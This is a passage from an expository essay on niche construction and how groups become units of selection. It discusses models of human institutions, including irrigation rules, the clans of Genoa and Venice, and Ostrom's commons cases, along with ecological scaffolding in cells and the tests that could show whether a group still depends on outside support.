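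The extended phenotype can account for some effects on distant descendants, though the website claims it misses them entirely. The website's own reading list includes a 2008 model by Laurent Lehmann of "posthumous extended phenotypes," in which building can evolve because it benefits the builders' descendants. Building can evolve this way if descendants tend to stay where their ancestors built, but not if the next occupants are unrelated. For example, Nile monitors, large lizards that lay their eggs in termite mounds, benefit from the warmth without spreading any termite genes.

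The physiologist J. Scott Turner offers a third description in *The Extended Organism* (2000), which treats structures that animals build as external organs. Laland and Sterelny report Turner's example of earthworms, which use the soil they have worked as an extra set of kidneys. Similarly, a mound that carries away carbon dioxide would be part of the termites' breathing apparatus, and the organism would be the colony together with its mound.

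Turner's view fits the way a living colony regulates and repairs its mound. It is less help in explaining why mound building spread, since knowing what an organ does isn't enough to work out which alleles selection favored. It also counts the mound as part of the colony, which makes it harder to say that the mound selects for organized colonies. A group's boundary can shift in this way as the group takes over work that its surroundings used to do.

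### What the disagreement changes

Both sides can use the same models. In the simulation of founding size, a skeptic can say that a gene for small groups spread because it became associated with a gene for cooperation, while a supporter can say that individuals created social conditions that rewarded cooperation. The simulated individuals leave the same number of offspring under either description. Scott-Phillips and colleagues likewise conclude that the two accounts of milk digestion currently differ more in how they explain it than in their findings or predictions.

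The choice of explanation affects what researchers treat as fixed. Laland and Sterelny give the example of rabbits, which breed in warrens. Someone studying how rabbits evolve resistance to a virus can take the warren for granted, but someone studying how rabbits and hares diverged can't, because hares don't breed in warrens. By the same reasoning, a researcher can treat a mound as fixed when studying whether it helps today's colony, but has to treat both as changing when studying whether colonies and mounds have shaped each other.

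In *How Individualized Niches Arise*, Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues think the two sides can be partly reconciled. They treat the ways organisms alter their niches as evolved mechanisms that in turn affect selection, and they distinguish changing an environment from choosing one or adjusting to it. They also emphasize differences between individuals. For example, some California harvester ant queens tolerate other queens when founding a colony, while others kill them, so some colonies have several unrelated queens and others have only one. They suggest that colony density, food availability and the level of aggression help determine which behavior selection favors. Biologists can test this by comparing how many new queens and males each kind of colony produces under different conditions, whether or not they call the queens' behavior niche construction.

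## Do human institutions create the conditions for their own survival?

Farmers who share an irrigation canal have much the same problem as sociable weavers under a common thatch. Every farmer benefits from the canal, but clearing it is hard work, and anyone who takes water out of turn leaves less for the others. Many communities deal with such problems through an institution, a set of rules that people make and enforce, which changes what each of them gains by cooperating. A fine for skipping canal work, for example, alters the social niche by lowering the payoff for defecting.

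Rules, like mounds, need upkeep. People have to negotiate them, monitor compliance and punish offenders, but anyone can leave this work to others. An institution completes the feedback loop if living under it makes people more willing or better able to maintain it.

### A model of rules and canals

In *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, Powers and Lehmann (2013) simulate people living on 50 patches of land that each support about 20 people at first. Loners follow no shared rules and receive nothing from the group. Cooperators join the institution on their patch and contribute to a common good, while defectors join but contribute nothing.

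Each joiner has a preferred share, h, of the common good to spend on technology that lets the land support more members, such as irrigation. The group adopts the average h and spends the remaining 1 − h on catching and punishing defectors. Everyone then reproduces and dies. The children inherit their parents' type and preference, apart from occasional mutations, and some move to other patches.

An individual's expected number of surviving children is its growth rate divided by a measure of crowding. The growth rates are:

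- Loner: 2
- Cooperator: 2 − I − C
- Defector: 2 − I − (1 − h)BN/D

I is the fixed cost of negotiating the rules and C is the cost of contributing, both 0.1 in the main runs. B is the amount each cooperator produces, 0.9. The last term is the punishment budget divided equally among the defectors, where N and D are the numbers of cooperators and defectors on the patch.

Cooperators grow faster than defectors when each defector loses more than C to punishment. In a group with equal numbers of both, each defector loses 0.135 if h is 0.85, so cooperators grow faster. If h is 0.95, each loses only 0.045, and defectors grow faster. The same punishment budget takes far more from each defector when there are few of them, so a group that lets defectors become common may not recover.

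Investment in technology raises K, which measures how many joiners the land can support:

K = 20 + 300(1 − e^(−0.0075hBN))

Loners get none of this increase. The next table applies the formulas to a patch with 20 people, no defectors, and h at 0.85.

| Cooperators | Loners | Children per cooperator | Children per loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
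| 15 | 5 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

The first few cooperators do worse than loners because they contribute to the institution but can't build much. Once they make up about half the patch, they do better than loners, and their advantage grows as they build more. Most of the studies of biofilms and nests didn't compare organized groups with loners.

Cooperators took over in the simulations, and K rose from 20 to around 200. When Powers and Lehmann raised the maximum possible increase in K from 300 to 3,000, groups grew from 20 to about 1,000 members. In both cases, h settled between 0.8 and 0.9, so groups spent 80–90% of the common good on technology and the rest on punishment.

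Competition between patches explains why h settles there. Groups that punish too much have little left for technology, while groups that punish too little fill up with defectors. Groups in between grow larger and send out more migrants, who take their preferences with them. This doesn't require war or the extinction of any group. When Powers and Lehmann simulated a single patch, everyone lived under the same rules, so no one gained an advantage from their own preference and h drifted. Whenever it drifted close to 1, defectors replaced the cooperators. Loners then replaced the defectors, who were still giving up resources for an institution that no longer produced anything.

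### Why groups had to start small

Powers and Lehmann ran the model 100 times for each of many settings. Cooperators could reliably take over only if the patches started small. When migrants spread evenly across all the patches, the starting size had to be below 17. When most children stayed at home, cooperators lived among relatives and could take over somewhat larger patches. But once cooperators made up more than 95% of the population, they never fell below that level, even in groups far too large for the institution to have started in them.

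The exact threshold depends partly on an assumption about competition. In the formulas, each loner reduces a joiner's success by the same amount whatever the patch's size, and larger patches hold more loners. A first cooperator among nine loners on a patch for ten would expect 1.17 children, but among 29 loners on a patch for 30 it would expect only 0.73. Without this assumption, small patches would probably still be easier to take over, because joiners are more likely to make up half of a small group by chance than half of a large one.

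The result also depends on excluding loners from the technology. If loners could draw water from the canal without joining, they would benefit too, and the cooperators' advantage would shrink. The model also leaves out ecological inheritance, since K depends only on what the present generation contributes. Real canals outlast the people who dig them, which could help a group survive a bad generation or let a generation benefit from its ancestors' work while contributing little itself.

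Powers and Lehmann tried several other ways of making the rules and got similar results when a group adopted its most common preference or that of a single leader. In another version, joiners could skip the negotiations to avoid the effort. Only a small fraction kept negotiating, but that was enough to maintain the institution.

Powers and Lehmann cite estimates of population density as evidence that technology can raise K so much. Hunter-gatherers usually lived at less than 0.1 people per square mile, early farmers without irrigation at about 4, and early irrigation farmers at 16 to 25. These figures make the growth plausible, but they don't show that rules about sharing work and water caused it. Boyd and Richerson also argue, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, that mobile hunter-gatherers cooperated on a large scale. If they are right, farming can't be the only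 route to cooperation in large groups.

### Sharing food and choosing company

In the model of rules and canals, punishment makes cooperation benefit the individual. An institution can also help cooperation spread if it only reduces the individual's disadvantage from cooperating. In *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002) call a group's institutions a niche and simulate two that reduce the disadvantage of altruists.

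Their simulated population has 20 groups of about 20 people. An altruist gives up 1 unit of resources so that its partner gains 2. Everyone also has 10 units from other sources, so in a group without institutions, non-altruists have about 10% more children. Altruism passes from parent to child genetically, while each group passes on its institutions by culture. One institution is sharing, in which members pool a fraction t of their resources and divide it equally. The other is segmentation, in which members meet their own type with probability s and a random member otherwise. Segmentation is a form of assortment. If c is the cost of altruism and b the benefit to the partner, altruists fall behind the other members of their group by

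(1 − t)(c − sb)

With c = 1 and b = 2, the gap is 1 unit when a group has neither institution. Sharing half of all resources reduces it to 0.5, and so does segmentation with s = 0.25. Together they reduce it to 0.25.

Altruists are still at a disadvantage, but in this model war favors them. A group fights about once every four generations, and the group with more resources wins. Altruists make their group richer, so groups with many altruists tend to win. The losers all die, and the winners' descendants occupy both sites and keep the winners' institutions.

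All runs began without altruists or institutions. On average, altruists made up 6% of the population when neither institution could evolve and 52% when both could. Institutions also allowed altruism to survive in larger groups. Altruists were in the majority only in groups of up to about 8 people without institutions, but in groups of up to about 22 when both could evolve.

But the institutions didn't last. Sharing and segmentation burden the group, and they protect altruists most when a group has similar numbers of altruists and non-altruists. When nearly everyone is an altruist, the institutions still burden the group but add little protection. Groups with less sharing and segmentation then win more wars, both institutions decline, and altruism usually collapses soon afterward.

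The result also depends on frequent, deadly wars. When Bowles and colleagues let the frequency of war vary, long peaceful periods led to sharp falls in altruism. For the share of deaths due to warfare in societies without states, they cite an average of 16% from archaeological studies and 19% from ethnographic studies. However, they acknowledge that very little is known about group conflict in early human history, the period the model is meant to represent.

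### Institutions that undermine themselves

In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) offer a general account of why some institutions last and others don't. They start with the self-enforcing institution, in which each person does best by following the rules as long as the others do. This idea explains why people follow the rules at a given time, but not why the rules would ever break down without an outside shock.

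Greif and Laitin argue that institutions slowly change things that people treat as fixed, such as wealth, loyalties or the size of the population, which they call quasi-parameters. A small change in one of them usually doesn't affect anyone's behavior, and people may not notice it. Over time, though, such changes can widen the range of conditions in which following the rules is the best choice, which makes the institution self-reinforcing. If they narrow that range, the institution is self-undermining. A self-undermining institution can look stable for decades and then collapse after a shock it would once have survived.

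An institution can reinforce itself even while it becomes less beneficial. Greif and Laitin give the example of public pensions, which may help people live longer and give them less reason to have many children. With more pensioners and fewer workers, each person can expect less from the system. But pensioners become a larger share of voters, so political support for pensions grows.

Group size can be a quasi-parameter too. In the 2013 model, the burden of negotiation was fixed, even though groups grew from 20 members to hundreds. *Playing the political game* (Powers, Perret and Currie, 2023) instead made the burden depend on how long members take to agree. Larger groups take longer, particularly when all members have similar influence, which leaves less time for farming. Under a wide range of conditions, larger groups evolved leaders with much more influence than everyone else. An institution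 that helps a group grow can therefore change who makes the group's rules.

### Genoa and Venice

For their main historical case, Greif and Laitin compare two Italian trading cities. In both, powerful clans cooperated to profit from Mediterranean trade, and each clan had to be kept from seizing the city.

In Genoa, from about 1096, elected consuls from the main clans governed the city. Peace depended on deterrence, because each of the two strongest clans expected the other to attack if it saw a chance. Cooperation made the city richer but also made control of it more valuable. In an invented example of this effect, two clans share a city's gains equally, and attacking costs 2 units of wealth. A successful attacker takes all the gains, while an unsuccessful one gets nothing.

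| City's gains | Each clan's share in peace | Attacking pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 70% |
| 40 | 20 | 55% |

A clan that briefly has a 60% chance of winning would keep the peace in the poorer city but attack in the richer one. Genoa's clans prepared for such moments by fortifying their neighborhoods, recruiting followers, and teaching their members loyalty and revenge.

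From 1154, Emperor Frederick Barbarossa's threat to northern Italy hid the problem, because the clans worked together against it. When civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war. The city had been peaceful before 1154 without an imperial threat, but by 1164 the clans had much more to fight over.

In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a new arrangement. Each year the city hired an outsider, the podestà, who brought soldiers and judges and would side against any clan that tried to take over. The city paid the podestà at the end of the term. A clan in sole control would have had no reason to pay, so the podestà's threat to oppose a takeover was credible. The arrangement restored peace for a time, but it only balanced the clans against each other. They kept arming and recruiting, and eventually no podestà could restrain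 them.

Venice's clans had also fought over the office of doge, the city's ruler. Starting in 1032, the Venetians limited the doge's power through councils. They chose each new doge through a sequence of lotteries and committees, and no committee could include two members of the same family. Many offices had short terms, and every important clan received a share of the profits from the city's political power, regardless of its strength. If one clan tried to seize the city, it could expect the others to unite against it. Clans therefore had little reason to build up their forces, and as they grew weaker, the arrangement became easier to maintain.

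The comparison fits the theory well, but Greif and Laitin chose the cities knowing how their histories turned out. They also think Venice probably began with less inequality between its clans and had a series of able leaders. Either advantage could have helped Venice stay peaceful even under Genoa's rules. The evidence that Genoa's institutions changed its clans is stronger than the evidence that Venice's institutions would have saved them.

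### Who pays the guards?

Some of the longest-lasting institutions on record are rules for sharing water and land. Powers and Lehmann draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, which describes irrigation communities called *huertas* around Valencia, Murcia and Alicante in Spain. These communities have managed themselves for about six hundred years, with rules that set how much water each farmer may take and when. In the Philippines, the rules of irrigation groups called *zanjeras* set how often members must help build and maintain the system.

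In both the huertas and the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, an assembly of users made the rules. The users watched each other and also paid guards out of common funds. Farmers in the huertas often nominated one of their own as a monitor, who could keep a third of the fine from any offender caught. The Japanese villages limited how much each household could harvest from common land. The monitors they hired to patrol it could demand money and saké from offenders.

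These payments address a problem in many theories of cooperation. If punishing is a burden to the punisher but benefits everyone, people can free-ride by leaving it to others. A monitor who earns a living from punishing has no such temptation. Ordinary members can also quickly remove a monitor who does the job badly, so a monitor loses more by neglecting the work than by doing it.

An institution could undermine itself by paying monitors only from fines. Monitors would earn less as people behaved better, and might stop looking for violations. Payments from common funds avoid this because they continue even when nobody breaks the rules. They also depend on the resource staying productive, which gives users a reason to protect both the resource and the payments.

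The cases show that people can maintain rules for centuries without a ruler imposing them. It is harder to tell which features kept the rules in place, since short-lived communities may also have had paid guards and assemblies. A stronger test would follow many communities from the start and compare how long their rules lasted. A huerta's long survival also doesn't show how much the rules favor organized groups, because that would require a comparison with farmers who irrigate alone.

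### Do societies evolve as units?

Waring and Wood argue in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* that culture is taking over from genes as the main way people inherit useful traits. People can learn and pass on something new within seconds, while genes take decades to reach the next generation. Many cultural solutions, such as hospitals and schools, also need organized groups. In their view, stronger groups can then develop and spread more culture, which makes people depend on groups still more.

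Waring and Wood propose measuring this dependence by the share of variation in individual fitness that comes from differences between groups. If two societies averaged one and three children per person, and everyone within each society had the same number, the share would be 100%. If both averaged two and people differed only within each society, it would be zero. They think the human share is rising, but they base this on examples such as centralized health care rather than measurements. A high share also wouldn't show that organization caused the differences between groups, because one group might live on better land.

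They describe the possible end point as an evolutionary transition in individuality, like the one in which single cells became parts of animals. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, objects that such a transition requires groups that reproduce as units. Animals have offspring that resemble them and compete, which lets selection build complex adaptations. Societies mostly persist or grow, and they rarely reproduce by forming daughter societies.

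Nejad Kourki also reports Kim Sterelny's doubts about competition between groups of foragers. People move freely between bands, which differ too little for selection between them to have much effect. Larger groups that share a language differ more, but they don't act as units. Sterelny suggests looking instead to other processes, including niche construction and ecological inheritance.

These objections weaken the claim that societies are becoming organisms more than they weaken the case for the feedback loop. In the model by Bowles and colleagues, groups do reproduce, since the winners of a war split into two groups with the same institutions. But in the model by Powers and Lehmann, patches never produce new patches. Successful groups grow and send out migrants, which is enough to spread their rules. The biologist Daniel McShea, whose argument Nejad Kourki develops, thinks growth alone would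 be too slow to produce rules as elaborate as those of a modern state, but he calls such judgments impressionistic because nobody has the necessary data.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

People often design their rules. In the model of rules and canals, the first cooperators need luck or relatives to reach half the patch, but real farmers could agree to start on the same day. Such design makes it easier to explain how institutions begin but harder to find evidence of selection, because a good fit between rules and circumstances may reflect good design instead. The same may be true when AI agents write the rules.

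It is easy to exaggerate how much people plan, though. *Cultural evolution as inheritance not intentions* argues that much of the archaeological record fits traditions handed down between generations, and that archaeologists who emphasize intention project modern academic thinking onto the past. Even deliberate rules have unintended effects. For example, Genoa's clans agreed to hire a podestà to keep the peace, and then prepared for war under his protection.

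Rules can also spread by copying, without descent. A village can quickly copy its neighbor's water rules, even if the neighbor sends no migrants and later dies out. Counting the descendants of successful groups would miss this, so researchers would have to trace the rules themselves. Copying can also separate a rule from the conditions that made it work. A city could copy Venice's lotteries, for example, but its clans might not expect all the others to unite against an attacker.

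The greatest difference may be power. A few people can keep an institution going because it benefits them, even if most members would be better off without it. Powers and Lehmann's version with a single leader doesn't test this, because the leader can't take a larger share of the common good than anyone else. *The dynamics of cooperation, power, and inequality in a group-structured society* (Tverskoi, Senthilnathan and Gavrilets, 2021) includes contests over power, which decide how groups divide what they produce together. Organized groups can also spread in ways that harm their members. Waring and Wood note that health and nutrition declined in the first generations of farmers, yet well-armed farming states took over most of the world.

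In Greif and Laitin's account of Nigeria, an institution reinforced itself without any such general benefit. British colonial rulers governed through salaried chiefs, who had an interest in persuading people that ethnic differences were natural and permanent. After independence, the federal government distributed money, much of it from oil, to regions and later to states. An ethnic group that wanted its own share had reason to claim that it was different from the group running its state. By 1996 the three original regions had become 36 states, almost all dominated by a single group, and each new state gave other groups a reason to ask for their own.

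## How can we tell whether a group still depends on outside support?

Federal money gave Nigeria's ethnic groups a reason to stay organized around their states. We can't tell from the groups' survival alone whether they would have stayed organized if the money had stopped. Biologists face a similar problem, because surroundings can hold a group of cells or animals together even when its members do nothing to maintain it.

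*Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* (Bourrat, 2022) gives the example of deer on a savanna where grass grows in scattered patches. The deer form herds only because they gather where the food is. When predators attack, faster herds leave more offspring, which are also fast. The herds vary, differ in success and pass on their speed, so they meet the usual requirements for evolution by natural selection, even though there would be no herds if the grass grew everywhere.

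### How the surroundings can turn cells into groups

A scaffold is an outside structure that makes groups behave as units of selection before they can do so unaided. In *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020) simulate a scaffold that consists only of scattered food and periodic dispersal. Each patch of food starts with a single cell, whose descendants multiply, use up the food and start to die. After a fixed time T, the program picks a few cells at random from all those still alive, uses each to start a new patch with fresh food, and discards the rest. A patch with twice as many survivors therefore starts about twice as many new patches.

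The patches compete as units even though the cells in them don't stick together, signal or cooperate. The patches differ from each other, some seed more new patches than others, and new patches resemble the old ones because each starts from a single cell. Black and colleagues call this ecological scaffolding.

Let x be the number of cells on a patch, y the food that remains, N the food at the start (1,000,000 units) and β the cells' growth rate. If we measure time in average cell lifetimes, the patch changes as follows:

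dx/dt = βxy/N − x

dy/dt = −βxy/N

Solving these equations for two growth rates shows why the time of dispersal matters:

| Growth rate | Cells alive at T = 10 | Cells alive at T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | about 3,000 | about 350 |
| 1.4 | about 55 | about 45,000 |

The fast cells are far ahead at T = 10, but by T = 30 they have run out of food and most have died. Black and colleagues started their populations at a growth rate of 1.8 and let it mutate. The rate rose to the maximum the program allowed when dispersal came at T = 10, but when dispersal came at T = 30, it fell until the number of cells peaked at about that time. Slow growth spread even though fast cells beat slow ones on any patch that contains both. The result also held under a fair amount of random variation in the timing of dispersal.

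Roles can evolve under the same conditions. In a second version of the model, a cell sometimes produces a helper, which eats but can't reproduce or found a patch. When helpers did nothing useful, selection eliminated them. When each helper slightly improved its patch's chance of sending out founders, selection with dispersal at T = 30 favored producing helpers at about 15% of divisions. Black and colleagues wrote the helpers and their benefit into the program, so the model explains why such a role would spread, but not how it would first appear.

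Such a scaffold could exist in nature. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* describes a pond in which bacteria form floating mats around separate reeds. When one mat sinks, cells from another can take over its reed. Black and colleagues took their idea from an experiment with *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which glass containers replaced the reeds. After ten life cycles, the most successful lineage had evolved a simple genetic switch between cells that form mats and cells that disperse. Black and colleagues report that the lineages have depended less on the scaffold as the experiment has continued.

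In the simulation, the cells still depend completely on outside support. If they could move between patches at any time, fast-growing mutants would spread from patch to patch, and the patches would stop competing as units.

### When a group can outlast its scaffold

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a group must go through endogenization, and so stop needing the scaffold, to count as an individual. Bourrat reports that the philosopher Ellen Clarke leaves open whether the mechanisms that keep groups distinct must be inside them, as long as the mechanisms are stable enough. Bourrat thinks they must be, because otherwise a small change in the surroundings could end the group, and we would have to count the deer herds as individuals.

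In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) worked out when endogenization can happen. In their model, a cell uses one unit of food at a time and then either divides or leaves to look for an empty patch. Once the food on a patch runs out, every cell still there dies and the food returns.

At first, Doulcier and colleagues gave each cell a fixed probability of dividing, whether or not it was with other cells. Each patch size had one best probability, and the population evolved toward it. When the patch size changed, the population evolved toward the new optimum, so nothing that had evolved under the scaffold lasted.

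They then let cells respond to each other. A trait θ sets the probability that a cell divides when it is alone and the probability that it leaves when another cell is present. At θ = 0.5, the presence of another cell makes no difference. At θ = 1, a lone cell always divides and one of the resulting pair always leaves, so the patch sends out one cell for every two units of food and wastes none.

The next table shows the number of cells a patch sends out before it empties. The values for θ = 1 come directly from the model's rules, and the others are approximate calculations from the same rules.

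| θ | Patch with 100 units of food | Patch with 20 units of food |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | about 9 | about 3 |
| 0.66 | about 5 | about 4 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |

In large patches, partly coordinated cells do worse than either alternative. At θ = 0.66, cells in a group usually leave, so the group stays tiny, and even a lone cell leaves about a third of the time, abandoning the remaining food. At θ = 0.41, most groups also end early, but about one in six grows large enough to last until the food runs out. In small patches, the food runs out too soon for a large group to help, so every step toward coordination is an improvement.

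Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height stands for reproductive success. In large patches, the landscape has two peaks, at θ = 0.41 and θ = 1, with a valley between them. In small patches, it has only the peak at θ = 1. A population in large patches can't cross the valley by small mutations, but the valley disappears while the population lives in small patches.

Doulcier and colleagues simulated this by starting populations at θ = 0.5 in large patches, where θ settled near 0.41. They then moved the populations to small patches for a time and back to large ones. Populations that had climbed well past the valley continued to θ = 1 and stayed there, while those that returned too early fell back to 0.41. After intermediate periods in small patches, the outcome depended on when the right mutations happened to arise.

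Three conditions have to hold for the trait to last:

- In the original surroundings, both the solitary and the collective way of life are stable.
- Under the scaffold, the solitary way of life is not stable.
- By the time the scaffold goes, the population has reached the collective side of the valley.

The scaffold can be permanent, and it can be rare. In another simulation, Doulcier and colleagues arranged 980 patches from rich to poor and started uncoordinated cells at the rich end. Coordination evolved only in patches with fewer than about 39 units of food. The coordinated cells then spread back into the rich patches, where they couldn't have evolved, and displaced the original type. Finding a collective in many environments today therefore doesn't show that it could have originated in all of them.

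These collectives are very simple, with only one or two cells in a patch at a time when θ = 1. When Doulcier and colleagues changed the assumptions to allow larger groups, the lasting effect tended to disappear as the number of cells grew. They also lifted the scaffold by making the patches large again and never removed them, so the result doesn't show that groups can survive without any outside structure.

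### A scaffold that disappears completely

Bourrat removes the barrier between groups in a model where one gene controls both how fast a cell grows and how sticky it is. Fast-growing cells tend to leave their patch, while slow-growing, sticky cells stay and make it harder for others to invade. Each patch holds limited food, and if its cells overuse it, they all die. Every T generations, a patch with slow enough cells can send out one of them to found a new group.

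Bourrat ran the model for 30,000 generations under 72 combinations of T and maximum group size. Without a scaffold, cells could move whenever they reproduced, and growth always rose nearly to its maximum of 2. With a scaffold, cells could move only every T generations, and in most conditions growth fell below 0.3. In a third set of runs, Bourrat applied the scaffold for 1,500 generations and then removed it permanently.

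In this third set, growth stayed below 0.5 when groups were small and could reproduce often. A slightly faster mutant could now leave its patch, but it helped to exhaust the food before its descendants could benefit. Cells returned to living alone when groups were larger, because the food was less easily exhausted, or when groups reproduced less often, because cells gained less by staying.

As in the model by Doulcier and colleagues, reverting requires crossing a fitness valley, which a large mutation could do but small ones can't. Bourrat allowed growth to change by only 1% of its maximum at a time, and notes that a single very fast-growing mutant would destroy the collectives. Groups would then need some way to suppress such mutants. Bourrat calls the results preliminary.

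Some reversals were very slow. With groups of up to 12 cells, the population reverted fully when T was 10, but when T was 9 it was still reverting at the end of the run. Anyone who had checked that population soon after the scaffold disappeared might have concluded that the groups could support themselves. Bourrat describes a similar effect in an earlier model by Eric Libby and colleagues. Cells that had spent longer in surroundings that favored groups took longer to return to living as single cells, but they did eventually return.

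### Scaffolds that the cells make

Ecological scaffolding explains how groups can become units of selection before they have any adaptations for it, but it assumes that suitable surroundings already exist. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) reports this objection from Watson and colleagues, who call the required conditions "fortuitous." The cells must happen to live among scattered food and disperse at the right time.

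Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, suggest that cells might sometimes make the scaffold themselves. Suppose cells produce waste as they feed, and the waste builds up around the edge of their food until it traps them. This divides open ground into walled patches, and selection can act on the groups inside. Coordinated cells might then evolve to use a second kind of food that no cell can exploit alone, so they would benefit from staying together.

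In an earlier version of the idea, Bourrat points out that the wall would initially harm the cells, because those trapped inside would eventually die out. That harm could favor mutants that occasionally start new patches. A structure can therefore begin to select for group life while making all the individuals inside it worse off.

The waste wall also avoids the usual free-rider problem at first, because cells produce waste anyway and can't save effort by leaving the wall to others. But as with the animals that eat leaf litter, building only as a by-product of feeding doesn't complete the feedback loop. That would require the groups that benefited to be the ones that kept producing walls, for example because uncoordinated cells used up their food and died out.

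Bourrat and colleagues left the formal model to future work, and as of early December 2026 none seems to have appeared. The closest recent work covers only parts of the idea. Champagnat, Fritsch and colleagues (2026), in *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon from fast ecological and slow evolutionary-environmental*, prove results about populations that slowly change their environment. They write the change in the environment as

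dE/dt = F(n, E)/log K

where n stands for the sizes of the populations relative to K, the scale of the whole community. This is Lewontin's second equation with a slower clock. If K is 1,000,000, the environment changes about 14 times more slowly than it would without the division. A wall of waste might build up in this way, over many cell generations. But the model has no groups. In one of its examples, two species each use up their own food while producing the other's, and depending on the starting point they either take turns being common or both die out.

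The simulation by Papale and colleagues comes closer in another respect, because in its final version units can spread between microenvironments that earlier units have altered. They explore whether these microenvironments could be forerunners of things that reproduce. But the simulation doesn't include cells that could evolve to cooperate. A model of the waste wall would have to start with uncoordinated cells, let their waste divide the space, and show that coordination then spreads where it otherwise would not.

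### How the outside becomes part of the organism

Instead of outgrowing its scaffold, a group can keep it and start producing it itself. Biologists may eventually stop calling the scaffold part of the environment.

The matrix that an animal's cells secrete between them, for example, lies outside each cell but is part of the animal's body. Bourrat and colleagues consider it essential to the origin of multicellular life. Shells may have a similar history. According to one disputed hypothesis, they began as a by-product of removing excess calcium and only later protected the animal from predators. Some relatives of the squid have since enclosed the shell inside their bodies.

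Bourrat and colleagues argue that any account of how multicellular life evolved is incomplete unless it includes this shift in the boundary. The shift also changes what it means to depend on outside support. An animal would fall apart without its matrix, but we don't count the matrix as outside support, because the animal's own cells make it and each new animal makes it again. So we need to ask whether the group needs the structure, who supplies it, and whether the group could replace it.

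Independence is also a matter of degree. Bourrat notes that even animals can partly revert, since on one view cancer cells are returning to an older way of life. No group can withstand every possible change, so anyone claiming that a group no longer needs support should say which support and under what conditions.

### Four ways to test a group

One test is to remove the structure. If the organization breaks down and doesn't return, the group depended on something it couldn't replace. If the organization lasts, the group may have become independent, but Bourrat's reversals were slow, so the experimenter has to watch for many generations.

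When a group reverts after the scaffold is removed, Doulcier and colleagues suggest that it may have spent too little time under the scaffold, which an experimenter could check by leaving it in place for longer. But if there was no valley to keep the group from going back, more time won't help. To distinguish these cases, they recommend trying many kinds of scaffold and looking for sudden changes in how the population evolves. Immediate changes in behavior are not enough evidence, since the acorn ants changed their contacts within days of moving to a different nest, without any selection.

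Removing a structure isn't enough to show whether a group still needs it, because the group may quickly rebuild it. Termites, for instance, soon plaster over holes in an occupied mound. An experimenter can remove the structure from two sets of groups and prevent one set from rebuilding. If both sets stay organized, they no longer need the structure. If only the groups that can rebuild stay organized, they still need the structure but supply it themselves. If neither set stays organized, either the support came from outside the groups or they couldn't rebuild in time.

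Blocking construction can harm a group in other ways, which makes the result hard to interpret. For example, a cholera bacterium that makes no polysaccharide also loses one of its own attachments to the matrix. Giving some of the blocked groups a replacement structure would help separate these effects. If those groups recover, the loss of the structure caused the harm.

Giving the structure to outsiders shows whether it favors organization or helps loners and loose groups just as much. As with nests, the experimenter should compare organized and unorganized groups, each with and without the structure, and count their descendants. The experimenter should also track the outsiders over time. If they become organized within their own lifetimes, the structure is shaping their behavior directly. If organization spreads only over generations, and doesn't spread among similar outsiders without the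 structure, the structure is probably selecting for it.

A good test of the waste wall would be to put cells that have never lived in groups into patches walled off by other cells' waste. If Bourrat and colleagues are right, coordination should evolve more often there than among the same cells on open ground.

*Let builders pay the cost without the effect.* Building uses energy, so a comparison of builders with non-builders measures the benefit of the structure minus its cost. The contests between matrix builders and non-builders on agar were of this kind. To separate the two, a third group has to pay for building while the experimenter prevents the structure from having any effect. Medical researchers use sham operations for a similar reason. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

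| Group | Pays the cost | Gets the structure | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-builders | No | No | 100 |
| Sham builders | Yes | No | 90 |
| Real builders | Yes | Yes | 105 |

The structure adds 15 and the work of building it takes away 10, so comparing only the first and last rows would show just the net difference of 5. If real and sham builders did equally well, the structure would have had no measurable effect on them, however much effort they put into it. To learn whether the structure favors organization, the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison with loners.

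Sham building requires one change to the program in a simulation, but it is hard to arrange with living cells because the material is difficult to separate from the energy spent on it.

### A sham test that found no effect

Sharma (2026) ran such a test in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, using a simulated world where chemicals react and spread across a grid. Each of its 512 agents occupies one square and can move, secrete a chemical or do nothing. The program rejects offspring whose genomes need too many resources to run, and adjusts this limit to keep the population going, but it doesn't score agents to decide which ones reproduce. In an earlier experiment under these rules, evolution continued but the agents' behavior stopped becoming more complex. Sharma wanted to know whether complexity would keep increasing if the agents could alter their surroundings.

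In the real condition, secreting used 0.05 units of an agent's energy and left the chemical in its neighborhood. In the sham condition, secreting used the same amount of energy, but the program didn't release the chemical. Sharma ran each condition 10 times for 50,000 generations. The average level of the chemical was 0.48 in the real runs and zero in the sham runs, so the manipulation worked. But the agents' behavior didn't become more complex in either condition, and a separate measure of the complexity of their action sequences was 0.068 in both.

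Sharma concludes that altering the surroundings isn't enough to break the ceiling in a system with this kind of genome. That is reasonable, but the result has little bearing on collectives because the agents are single units, with no groups that could reproduce or compete with loners. Sharma also measured complexity, and a population can become more cooperative without any member's behavior becoming more complex. In the model by Doulcier and colleagues, for example, the fully coordinated cells follow a simpler rule than their ancestors did.

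The agents may also have been unaffected by the chemical they secreted. Sharma's list of what an agent can sense includes its own energy and the local levels of two other chemicals, which were part of the simulated world from the start, but not the secreted chemical. Sharma also doesn't describe any effect of the secreted chemical on those two chemicals, on energy or on survival. If it had none, selection couldn't act on how the agents changed their surroundings, and the real and sham runs were bound to come out alike. A difference between the runs would have been good evidence that the chemical mattered, but the lack of one could mean that altered surroundings don't matter, or only that these agents couldn't detect them.

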